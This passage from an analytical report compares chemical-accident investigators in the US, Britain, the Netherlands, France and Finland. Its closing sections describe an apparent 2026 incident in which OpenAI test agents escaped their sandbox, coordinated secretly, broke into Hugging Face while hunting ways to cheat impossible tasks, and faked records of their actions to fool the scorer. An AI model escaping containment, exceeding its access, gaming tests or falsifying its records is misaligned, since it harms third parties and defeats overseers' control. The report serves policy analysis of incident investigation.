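| Investigations | 4 completed, 6 started (fiscal 2025) | 17 fuller and 139 brief ones completed (2025) | 80 fatal and 5,092 non-fatal ones completed within 12 months (2025–26) |
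| Inspections | None | None | 14,927, plus visits to major-hazard sites (2025–26) |

Very few of these figures can be compared directly. HSE has about 70 times as many staff as the CSB, but much of the work HSE's staff do is unrelated to investigating accidents. They inspect workplaces, authorize pesticides and regulate chemicals. In 2024–25 they also ran a new regulator for high-risk residential buildings in England, which left HSE in January 2026.

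HSE's investigators also collect evidence for trials. There were 250 prosecutions in the year to July 2026, according to Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). The two boards leave this work to regulators, police and prosecutors, whereas HSE pays for it from its own budget.

The number of investigations is misleading too. Schelfhout and colleagues found that a large Dutch investigation took roughly 4,000 to 18,000 hours on average, depending on the year. A brief case usually takes 12 to 26 hours, so all 139 brief cases together would have needed less time than one large investigation. HSE's non-fatal cases include accidents that injured one person at an ordinary workplace, which neither board would normally examine in depth.

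The Dutch board completed three industrial investigations in 2025 and the CSB completed four in fiscal 2025, although the United States has about 19 times as many people. The Dutch cases may well have been smaller, but a board that covers many sectors does not necessarily neglect factories, at least if the law requires it to investigate accidents in them.

### Where each investigator finds its expertise

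The CSB's process-safety engineers learn by seeing similar failures many times. An engineer who has investigated an overfilled tower at one refinery knows to ask at the next refinery how much of the tower the level gauge covers.

But an agency with 42 employees can lose a lot of this knowledge when a few people leave. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *FY25 CSB Congressional Budget Justification* calls the board a "micro-agency" and reports significant attrition. In fiscal 2025 a federal hiring freeze kept the board from filling important vacancies, including for technical specialists, and the board acknowledges that this reduced its capacity to investigate.

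HSE probably has the deepest expertise of the three. Its inspectors visit major-hazard sites and read their safety reports, so they see how plants work when nothing has gone wrong. The CSB's investigators rarely see this.

In 2025–26 HSE had 186 safety reports to assess from chemical, offshore and gas companies, and it assessed 158 of them on time. This is reassuring after the apparent delay in assessing the Buncefield safety report.

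HSE also has its own scientists and a laboratory at Buxton, Derbyshire, with enough land to test fires and explosions at full scale. HSE's *Annual science review* (2026) describes how these scientists combine investigations of real incidents with research and work on technical standards. The same scientist can therefore help to explain an explosion and to write a standard meant to prevent similar ones.

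But specialists with this expertise can share an industry's assumptions. The vapour explosion at Buncefield, for example, surprised both HSE and experts elsewhere. An outsider would probably not have predicted it either, but would have had less reason to defend the old assumption afterwards.

The Dutch board combines permanent investigators with hired specialists. In 2023 it had 44 investigator posts, plus advisers and secretaries who also work on cases. Most investigators belong to a particular sector. Shipping and aviation formed the two main groups that year, with smaller fields such as industry, rail and defence attached to them. Staff also share knowledge in 11 other areas, including food safety, construction and digital security.

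The board hires outside experts for skills it lacks, such as specialized technical testing. These experts and other external research made up about 12 percent of its spending between 2019 and 2023. The board also has a team of methodologists, who question investigators about whether their methods suit the problem. Investigators of factory fires and train crashes can both use this help, because they face similar problems in deciding whether the evidence supports a cause.

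### What a broad mandate allows

The cabinet asked the Dutch board to investigate the response to Covid-19 in the first months of the pandemic. The board divided the work into three parts, and the dates below come from the Institute for Government.

| Part | Start and publication | Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 7, 2020 – February 16, 2022 | The response up to September 2020 | The Netherlands was poorly prepared for a long crisis |
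| 2 | April 20, 2021 – October 12, 2022 | Vaccination, masks, school closures and the curfew between September 2020 and July 2021 | The effects of the measures remained uncertain because the government had not monitored and evaluated them enough |
| 3 | March 8, 2022 – October 25, 2023 | The whole crisis, from January 2020 to September 2022 | The government treated the pandemic mainly as a health crisis and gave other harm less attention |

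The third part examined how the cabinet decided when to tighten or relax the rules. The cabinet relied heavily on the number of occupied intensive-care beds and paid less attention to problems such as delayed treatment and long Covid. A healthcare board could have investigated the hospitals, but probably not the curfew or the school closures. It would therefore have struggled to judge whether the cabinet was considering the right harms.

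The board's investigators also collected evidence during the crisis, telephoning several key decision-makers every week and recording how they saw the situation. In most investigations, witnesses explain their decisions months later, when they have forgotten some of their reasons and know how things turned out.

The inquiry into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 needed less breadth. On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. All 298 people on board died, about two-thirds of them Dutch. Ukraine had the right to investigate but handed the task to the Netherlands. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in October 2015 that the missile came from a Buk air-defence system. It left the question of who fired the missile to a separate international criminal investigation.

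The board also asked why an airliner was flying over a war zone. Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and MH17 was flying at 33,000. The board found that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace completely, and that airlines and other governments had not recognized the danger either. An aviation board could have reached these conclusions, since they concern the safety of a flight route.

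But the Dutch board also investigated how the government had treated the victims' relatives, some of whom waited days for confirmation that a family member had been on board. An aviation investigator would not normally examine a government's crisis management. The board needed outside help to find out whether the Dutch intelligence services had known of a threat to airliners, so it asked the committee that oversees those services, which could read secret files.

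The board's inquiry into Citrix software is a better example of a problem that crosses sectors. Ministries, municipalities, hospitals and companies used the software to let employees work remotely. In December 2019 Citrix announced that a flaw in it could let attackers break in. The company suggested a temporary fix, but did not release the first updates until January. That month the Dutch government advised organizations to consider switching off their Citrix systems, and many employees could no longer work from home.

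In December 2021 the board reported that the warnings had not reached everyone at risk. Volunteer researchers had searched the internet and found vulnerable systems in the Netherlands. But the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that handles such warnings, mainly served ministries and vital services such as energy and water, and the law limited what it could pass on to other organizations. The board recommended that the government warn every potential victim and that software makers take more responsibility for the safety of their products.

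A hospital investigator could have asked why one hospital had not fixed its software, but could hardly have investigated the manufacturer or the national system of warnings. The Netherlands had no specialist cybersecurity board, which could have done nearly all of this. The National Cyber Security Centre had the technical knowledge, but it would have been investigating its own warnings.

### What breadth costs

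A broad board can lack knowledge even in a sector it investigates often. In October 2022 a ferry and a water taxi collided in the Schuitengat, a channel near the Dutch island of Terschelling. The Dutch board had very few shipping investigators available, so it filled part of the team with people from other sectors. The investigation then almost stopped for a time, while some of them worked on other cases.

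Someone from an organization involved in the case told Schelfhout and colleagues that the team knew less about shipping than expected. This person trusted the findings but had doubts about how specific the recommendations were, which they linked to the team's limited maritime experience. This is only one person's opinion, but shipping accounted for 69 percent of the board's investigations between 2019 and 2023, and industry for only about 2 percent. If the board can lack expertise in the sector it investigates most, it could also lack people who understand chemical reactors.

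The board has tried to reduce this risk. It added eight permanent posts in 2023, partly to hire fewer outsiders and keep more knowledge within the organization. But several specialists had left in the years before, and the board had no long-term plan for the skills it would need.

Large cases also draw on the same staff. The three Covid-19 investigations took 47,526 hours, 35 percent of the staff time spent on large and shorter investigations from 2020 to 2023. The board completed six to eight large investigations a year between 2014 and 2018, but only two or three a year between 2021 and 2023, mainly because of Covid-19. The fall in output was less severe than it looks, because the board was also clearing a backlog of shorter cases and each Covid-19 report combined several smaller investigations.

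Extra money did not solve the problem. The government set aside €9 million for the Covid-19 work so that the board could hire temporary staff and continue its other cases. The board spent €8.7 million, about half of it on its own employees' time. It started fewer new investigations and left part of its regular budget unused. Experienced investigators are hard to replace at short notice, even with money to hire them.

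Work on one case can also delay another at a specialized board. The CSB cleared its backlog only in December 2023, and some of the old cases dated from 2016. But when one refinery explosion delays the report on another, the investigators may learn something that helps with both, whereas an inquiry into school closures teaches them very little about refineries.

The broad mandate also makes it tempting to investigate political subjects. In 2023 the Dutch board chose digital, ecological and social safety as its priorities. Its 2025 caseload included the safety of migrant workers, children in the asylum system and people with severe mental illness. There is a good case for investigating these subjects, because these people depend on others for their safety and may have little power to demand an investigation.

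Many of the people Schelfhout and colleagues interviewed had doubts about the board investigating digital, ecological and social problems. Some outsiders feared that this would damage the reputation it had earned by investigating physical accidents, and pointed out that other institutions already study these problems. Employees wondered whether this was their job. The board had earlier discussed investigating sexual misconduct at the television programme *The Voice of Holland*, but some considered the subject too far from its expertise.

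The greatest difficulty is that these disputes often concern values as well as causes. Investigators can establish how a child came to harm in an asylum centre, but not how much the country should spend on asylum. In the board's 2019 annual report, its chair wrote that the board usually takes existing policy as given but sometimes has to ask whether a system can continue. The members and staff had no shared view of when to do this. A minister can dismiss the board as another political opponent if it questions policy too readily, but the board may miss the most important underlying cause if it never does so.

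Covid-19 also showed the limits of a safety board's authority. Parliament had hoped the board would make separate inquiries unnecessary, but parliament has since begun its own inquiry into the pandemic, covering decisions by the government and the lower house itself. The Institute for Government expects that inquiry to take three years. The board's three reports did not satisfy the demand for politicians to answer for their choices, and were not meant to.

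### France and Finland

France chose a specialized investigator but placed it inside a ministry. On September 26, 2019, a fire broke out at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen and a neighbouring warehouse. It burned more than 9,000 tonnes of material and sent black smoke across the city, though nobody died. France had permanent investigators for aviation, shipping and land transport, but none for industrial accidents. In December 2020 the government created one, the Bureau d'enquêtes et d'analyses sur les risques industriels (BEA-RI).

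The environment ministry oversees both the bureau and the inspectors of dangerous plants, but the bureau sits in the ministry's general inspectorate, outside the department that directs the inspectors. This makes it more independent than HSE's investigators but less independent than the CSB, because the same minister is responsible for the bureau and for plant safety. The arrangement let France set up a small specialist team without creating a separate agency, much as Britain placed its rail investigators in the transport department.

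One of the bureau's early cases was a fire in March 2021 at an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg. The bureau examined the power equipment where the fire seems to have started, the lack of an automatic extinguishing system and the trouble firefighters had cutting off the electricity. This was familiar work for industrial investigators, but the fire also took a huge number of websites offline, and some customers lost their data. Those losses had little to do with industrial safety, but the Dutch board could have investigated them along with the fire.

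Finland has an even smaller multi-sector board than the Netherlands. Its Safety Investigation Authority covers aviation, rail and shipping accidents, and major accidents of any other kind. It belongs to the Ministry of Justice, which does not regulate those industries. It has fewer than twenty permanent employees, who know how to run an investigation. It relies on outside experts for knowledge of the industry involved, and it trains them in its methods and appoints them to individual cases.

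This could speed up the start of a case, when the Dutch board has often lost time putting teams together. But many of the experts have careers in the industries they investigate, and in a small country they may know the people involved.

Finland also treats politically sensitive events differently. The government can appoint a team under the authority to investigate an exceptional event that is not an accident. It used this power for the early phase of the pandemic and for a large data breach at the city of Helsinki in 2024. The authority is therefore less tempted to seek out such subjects itself, but the government can also decide not to have an embarrassing event investigated, which a Dutch minister cannot do.

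### When method can replace knowledge of the industry

Shared methods work best for questions about organizations. BP's cuts to training, Chemie-Pack's repeated violations and the unused defect log at Buncefield have little to do with chemistry. An investigator who had seen managers ignore warnings on a railway would know to look for the same thing at a refinery. The Dutch board did not need to understand all of Citrix's code to find out who had received a warning.

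Methods are much less useful in the first days after an accident, when investigators have to decide what evidence to save. At Buncefield, part of the explanation was a missing padlock on the test lever of a switch. Someone who did not know how the switch worked might have had no reason to look for the padlock.

Knowledge of the industry also matters when a company offers a technical explanation that serves its interests. A board can hire an expert to check, but its own staff must know enough to choose the expert and to judge any disagreement. After the Turkish Airlines crash, the Dutch board had aviation investigators who could weigh Sidney Dekker's study against Boeing's comments, so it didn't have to simply trust one or the other.

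A multi-sector board therefore probably does not need a full department for every industry. It can manage with a few permanent specialists in each important industry if it can quickly find outside experts who do not depend on the company under investigation. Such experts would be much harder to find in an industry where nearly everyone who understands the technology works for the few companies that make it. The board would then need to hire more specialists of its own before the first serious accident.

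## Whose findings change practice?

Expertise helps an investigator find the right cause, but someone still has to correct the problem. After the imagined solvent explosion, an investigator might conclude that every plant with similar tanks should test the air across the whole roof before anyone welds there. The CSB and the Dutch Safety Board would have to persuade others to make that change, whereas HSE could order much of it itself.

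### From a finding to a change

The CSB would probably send one recommendation to the plant's owner and another to OSHA, whose rules cover many more plants. CSB staff then monitor what each recipient does, and the board's members vote on each recommendation's status. They rate the response to an open recommendation "acceptable" if the recipient has a suitable plan and a timetable, and can rate it "unacceptable" if the recipient disagrees or sends nothing within 270 days.

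The 270 days are the board's own rule and apply to everyone, while the 180-day legal deadline applies only to the EPA and the Secretary of Labor. Even if one of them refuses a recommendation, the written reasons give Congress, unions and journalists something specific to challenge.

Companies have no such deadline, and some ignore the board. Yenkin-Majestic, the Ohio manufacturer that the board publicly criticized in October 2026, did not answer several of the board's letters. One came after the company had pleaded guilty to a federal crime connected with the explosion, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026). Bad publicity is unlikely to make the company act, since even a criminal conviction did not.

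The Dutch Safety Board's recommendations are not binding either, but the board has a legal mandate to check whether recipients follow them. Recipients should report on their progress, and the board publishes their official responses. According to the Institute for Government, the board published 23 follow-up reports on earlier recommendations in 2023. That is more than all the large and shorter investigations it completed that year, so checking old recommendations is a substantial part of its work.

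The Institute for Government credits the board with influencing laws and working practices in several sectors. For example, its recommendations after the loss of flight MH17 influenced international procedures for flying over war zones. A permanent board can return to a subject years later, which Lord Newton's temporary board could not do after Buncefield.

HSE can often act on its findings without having to persuade others. It could order the plant to stop welding until it had tested the air properly, look for the same mistake elsewhere, rewrite its guidance and prosecute the company. But a minister has to make new regulations, and local planners decide what developers may build next to a chemical plant.

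### What a closed recommendation means

By early December 2026 the CSB had made 1,061 recommendations and closed 932 of them, or 88 percent, up from 76 percent in January 2017.

Part of the improvement comes from the board making fewer new recommendations. In fiscal 2025 it made 25 and closed 51, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. The share of closed recommendations rises whenever the board closes more than it makes, even if recipients act no faster than before.

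The board also closes some recommendations that have not been completed, because it decides that further argument is pointless, it changes its mind, or the recommendation no longer applies. It closed three recommendations to Evergreen Packaging, which had a fire at its paper mill, because they no longer applied. Of the 599 recommendations that the board had closed by January 2017, 523 had led to action it accepted, according to CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*. Another 44 no longer applied, the board had reconsidered or replaced 9, and 23 had received an unacceptable response or none.

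The overall rate can also hide large differences between recipients. Here is a hypothetical example:

| Recipient | Recommendations | Closed after acceptable action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Regulators | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 84% |

Despite the 84 percent figure, regulators have ignored or refused most of what the board asked of them. A regulator can change the rules for a whole industry, while a company usually changes only its own plants, so the 12 changes regulators have not made could easily affect more workers than the 76 that companies have completed.

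The board's headline totals do not separate companies from regulators. The best available breakdown is in CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022), which covers the 156 recommendations the board closed between October 2014 and September 2019. Companies and their plants received 56 of these. Trade, professional and standards organizations received 35, state and local governments 30, the federal government 27, and others, such as unions and universities, 8.

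The report does not give the number of recommendations each group carried out, so the approximate results below are based on what the recommendations asked for and how many of each kind the staff set aside before choosing a sample to check. The results assume that the staff set aside every completed recommendation of the kinds in the first three rows.

| What the recommendation asked for | Closed | Carried out |
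|---|---|---|
| A new or changed regulation | 31 | 18 (58%) |
| An industry guide or standard | 34 | 28 (82%) |
| Sharing information | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| Everything else, including changes at companies and stronger enforcement | 87 | 61 (70%) |
| Total | 156 | 111 (71%) |

Recommended regulations did worst, though the gap is much smaller than in the hypothetical example. The table probably makes regulators look better than they were, because it leaves out recommendations that were still open, such as the one made after Texas City that OSHA has still not adopted. But some of the 13 regulations the board gave up on may have been bad ideas.

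Whether a recommendation is followed seems to depend on how much it asks for as well as who receives it. After a release of poisonous hydrogen sulfide at a Texas oilfield site run by Aghorn Operating, the board asked OSHA to publish a safety bulletin or something similar, and OSHA did. But OSHA has resisted the board's request for a general rule on combustible dust for many years. Morrison's *Recap* of the board's meeting reports that the members voted unanimously to call OSHA's response unacceptable. According to The Pump Handle's *Preventable deaths and unacceptable progress* (2013), the board also acknowledged OSHA's progress and the obstacles it faced.

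In May 2017 a dust explosion at the Didion Milling corn mill in Wisconsin killed five workers. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that Didion arrange expert reviews of its dust hazards and explosion controls. Didion has done so, and the board has closed both recommendations. OSHA had still not started work on a general rule for combustible dust in February 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board Renews Call for OSHA Standard on Combustible Dust* (2026).

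Private bodies that write rules for everyone can be just as slow. CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* lists two requests for changes to the International Fire Code, from 2003 and 2008, that are still open, although the board now accepts the plans for both. By contrast, a molasses company and a trade association for corn refiners completed recommendations from May 2026 within about five months. They only had to correct safety data sheets or alert members to a hazard, which is much easier than agreeing on a rule that thousands of buildings must follow.

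Rule changes tend to last. The board's staff confirmed that all 18 regulations and all 28 guides and standards in the second table were still in effect. They had less evidence about companies. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence to Closed Recommendations* (2007) criticized the board for not checking whether recipients kept following closed recommendations. The board now checks a sample every five years, but federal paperwork rules require it to get special approval to question more than nine organizations.

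For the 2020 check, the staff sent questionnaires to nine organizations about 22 recommendations. Eight replied, and Chevron declined. Fifteen of the 18 recommendations covered by the replies were still in effect, and one of the other three had lapsed because the plant had closed. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the companies were reporting on themselves, whereas an HSE inspector could have visited to check.

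### The valves that nobody could reach

Suppose the explosion also breaks a pipe from another solvent tank. Solvent will keep feeding the fire until someone closes a valve, but the valve is next to the flames. Remote isolation equipment lets workers close it from a safe place, or closes it automatically.

Three American plants lacked adequate remote isolation equipment when they had disasters in 2019, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). In March, tanks at a storage terminal in Deer Park, Texas, burned for days. In June, a Philadelphia refinery released about 676,000 pounds of hydrocarbons in a fire that caused an estimated $750 million in damage, and it never reopened. In November, explosions at a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, started fires that lasted for more than a month. Remote isolation could have made these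 disasters much smaller, though it would not necessarily have prevented the first leaks.

The board already knew about the problem. It had asked Valero, a refining company, to install remotely operated shut-off valves wherever Valero's own standard called for them, and by September 2019 it had closed that recommendation as completed. But the valves protected only Valero's refineries, and the Port Neches explosions happened two months later at another company's plant.

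In July 2024 the board published a study of the problem across the industry. It found that guidance on remote isolation had existed for years but that companies had not followed it consistently. CSB's *Remote Isolation of Process Equipment* (2024) therefore made three recommendations:

- The American Petroleum Institute should specify when plants must install the equipment, using the word "shall" instead of "should".
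- The EPA should require companies to evaluate whether they need it when they assess their hazards.
- OSHA should add a similar requirement to its own rules on process safety.

The board asked less of the two regulators than of the trade association. It wanted the regulators to require an evaluation, not the equipment itself. A company could do the evaluation and decide that it did not need new valves, but an inspector could at least ask to see its reasons.

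The institute responded first, sending the board proposed wording and a timetable. On March 16, 2026, the board's two members voted to accept the plan (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*). The wording will go into a guide to refinery valves, but the board had asked for a publication that also applied to chemical plants and storage terminals. Two of the three disasters in 2019 happened at such sites. The board thinks the proposal appears to meet its aims, but the final text will have to make clear that it applies beyond refineries.

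Bureaucracy Times reported in November 2026 that the recommendations to the EPA and OSHA were still open. When the board issued them, it gave both the status "awaiting response or evaluation" (CSB, *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2024, for OSHA; CSB, *Status Change Summary EPA (Remote Isolation R2)*, 2024, for the EPA). That status can mean that an agency has not replied or that the board has not finished assessing its reply, so we cannot tell from it whether either agency met the legal deadline of January 2025.

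Neither agency has finished a rule, which is unsurprising because federal rules take years to write. But a plan with a timetable takes much less time, as the petroleum institute showed.

In 2024, the CSB urged plants to assess their equipment immediately, without waiting for new rules (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases New Study Calling for Greater Use*). On November 12, 2026, it released a video that renewed its warning. A careful company may take this advice, but companies that ignored the earlier guidance are probably the most likely to ignore it.

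### What if the regulator overlooks its own failings?

HSE would have had an advantage here. If it had decided that British plants needed remote isolation, it could have started checking for it on its next inspections, as it checked fuel depots after Buncefield.

However, a regulator can use its powers only on problems it recognizes. If it overlooks its own part in an accident, it may use those powers to fix one plant while its inspectors keep making the same mistake at others.

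This is a serious objection for accidents in which the regulator played a part, but many findings do not concern the regulator. Only three of the board's 26 recommendations after Texas City went to OSHA. For most technical problems, such as a switch that stops working without its padlock, a regulator that can order repairs will probably protect people sooner than a board that can only recommend them.

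But a single recommendation about OSHA's inspection policy could matter more than several about BP's equipment, because the policy affected every refinery OSHA was responsible for. We therefore can't conclude that the regulator's failings matter in only about a tenth of cases. The refinery inspection programme that OSHA started afterwards suggests that outside criticism can change a regulator, even when the critic has no power over it.

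The CSB's disagreements with OSHA are also public, whereas the review of HSE's work before Buncefield stayed private for years. An American union that wants a dust rule can point to the CSB's recommendation and ask OSHA why it has not acted.

A regulator's blind spots also make it unfair to compare the designs by the share of their recommendations that lead to action. A regulator could score close to 100 percent by recommending only what it already intended to order, since the harder recommendations it never made would not count against it. A separate board could raise its score in the same way, by asking OSHA for bulletins instead of rules.

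### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

Safety investigations are meant to prevent accidents, so comparing the number of accidents would be better, but national accident rates provide very little evidence about which design works best.

The first problem is that the three countries have different industries. The United States has many more refineries and chemical plants than the Netherlands, and a fair comparison would have to account for the age, size and materials of these sites. The countries also have different rules about which accidents companies must report.

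Even within one country, a rise in reports may not mean a rise in accidents. The CSB received 46 reports of chemical releases in the three months to November 2025, and the three-month average was the highest yet, according to Safety+Health. Plants may have become more dangerous, or more companies may have learned about a reporting rule that was only five years old. A good investigator can also make a country look worse, because companies that trust it may report accidents they would otherwise have kept quiet.

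Major disasters are easier to count, but they are too rare to show whether a board works. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of a major chemical disaster each year, and a new board cuts this to 5 percent, which would be a great success. The country would then have a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, but it would have had a 35 percent chance without the board, so nobody could be confident after a quiet decade that the board had made the difference.

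Countries also tend to create investigators after disasters, as the Netherlands did after Enschede and Volendam. Any later fall in accidents might have happened because frightened companies took more care, or because an unusually bad period had ended. Inspections, insurance and equipment also affect the number of accidents, and they can change at the same time as the investigator.

The CSB acknowledges that it has not measured its own effect. In its follow-up report, it says that the survey of closed recommendations was not designed to determine their impact, and that better data on how often chemical accidents happen would help.

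Researchers could learn more by following one recommendation at a time. For remote isolation, they could count how many plants had the equipment before the board's study and how many have it now. They could then compare how long leaks lasted and how much escaped at plants with and without it. Counting leaks wouldn't show whether the equipment works, because it only limits a leak after it has started.

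California has strengthened its process-safety rules for refineries, and the Torrance refinery told the CSB that it had updated its safety plan to match. Researchers could also compare near misses at Californian refineries with those at similar refineries in other states, before and after the rules changed. They would need several years of data from before the change to check that the two groups had been following similar trends. They would also have to make sure that California had not simply become better at recording near misses.

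To compare the three designs, researchers could choose a hazard that all three countries have faced, such as overfilled fuel tanks. They could measure how long other plants took to install better protection after an accident, then visit a sample to check whether it still worked. They should also ask independent experts to look for causes that the original investigators missed, including mistakes by the regulator. Otherwise, the comparison would favor an investigator that quickly fixed every problem except its own.

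## Who investigates AI incidents now?

The United States has no equivalent of the CSB for AI. When an AI system gets out of control, the company that built it usually investigates, and outsiders see what the company agrees to show them. The fullest example so far is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

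### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a long task without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was measuring how well its agents could hack, so it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were mainly looking for clues about how to cheat on the test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

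Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a security alert led it to the agents' activity on July 19. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

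OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know about the messages. They fixed the problems they could see, and the tests resumed. After a chemical accident, an investigator would ask why the team's observation never reached the people who needed it, and would treat that failure as a possible underlying cause.

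### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI investigated the incident with help from advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike. On July 29 OpenAI (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, would also assess how the models had behaved.

Their agreement with OpenAI covered the period from June 26 to July 13, which OpenAI chose, and seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed.

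At about the same time, METR published its view of what a thorough independent investigation would need. The three investigators got considerably less:

| What METR said investigators would need | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts, and 1.2 million entries from the message board |
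| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI, after an original plan for two |

Their account of what the agents did is still fairly reliable. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board.

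The investigators' account of why the agents carried out the attack is less certain. Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and found that it often accepted the agents' own view of events. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

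OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its model. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. They say the report mentions every cut that was important to their conclusions. One of the cuts it mentions removed information about how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which might help to explain the agents' behaviour. A company can comment on a draft report from the Dutch Safety Board, but it cannot delete any of it.

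The agreed scope was probably a more serious limit than the lack of time. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and repairs. The dates excluded the warning in May and the days after July 13, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. By contrast, when the CSB investigated the Texas City tower overflow, it examined BP's staffing, budget cuts and earlier accidents.

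The question about the test, which OpenAI had asked for, came closest to an underlying cause. It led to the useful finding that many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own analysis supports this, because 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board had never been solved by any of its models.

OpenAI deserves some credit for giving outsiders access, which no law required. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigation. But another company could refuse. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that do not.

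### What members of Congress could not find out

Twenty-nine members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on August 10 with 23 questions and asked it to publish its logs of the incident. They also called for hearings and a full congressional investigation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after their deadline, and referred them to material such as its technical presentation and the METR and Redwood report.

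Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had led the letter, called the reply insufficient. According to Casar (2026), OpenAI had still not explained:

- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing;
- what lay behind reports of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests;
- how it had classified the models under its own safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place;
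- how often in the past year models working inside the company had exceeded their authority;
- what had happened to the data and credentials that the agents took.

Most of these questions concern management and oversight, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

Casar also complained that OpenAI's reply named no law enforcement or government agency that the company had informed. Yet a spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI also notified the European Union's authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI could therefore have given at least a partial answer, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel one, whereas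 the CSB could have issued a subpoena.

On July 30 a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation, according to MeriTalk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own, according to Mission Local. An attorney general enforces the law, so Bonta's investigation is closer to OSHA's work at Texas City than to the CSB's.

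The disclosure prompted at least one other company, the rival AI developer Anthropic, to look for similar problems in its past cybersecurity tests. Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It could only encourage other AI companies to check their own tests, whereas HSE sent inspectors to 108 fuel depots to look for weaknesses after Buncefield.

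### Why California did not require a report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena found that the three laws define the term identically. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
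- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make or release weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

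The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The office did not explain in either statement which part of the definition the incident failed to meet.

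One possible reason is that it happened during an evaluation. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the text better, because the law excludes tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack.

It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents faked part of the record of their actions. But these were small experiments, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the test's automated scorer, not people. Lawyers could dispute whether the scorer counts as part of the developer's monitoring.

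Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because the incident caused limited financial harm and was far from a disaster. One could reasonably argue that the incident did meet it, because OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded the company's control, and the law lists both as ways a catastrophe could happen.

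The timing would have been a problem even with a clearer definition. A developer has 15 days to report after it discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. OpenAI's 15 days would have run out in early August, about three weeks before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the faked records. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting law should produce such information rather than require a company to have it before reporting.

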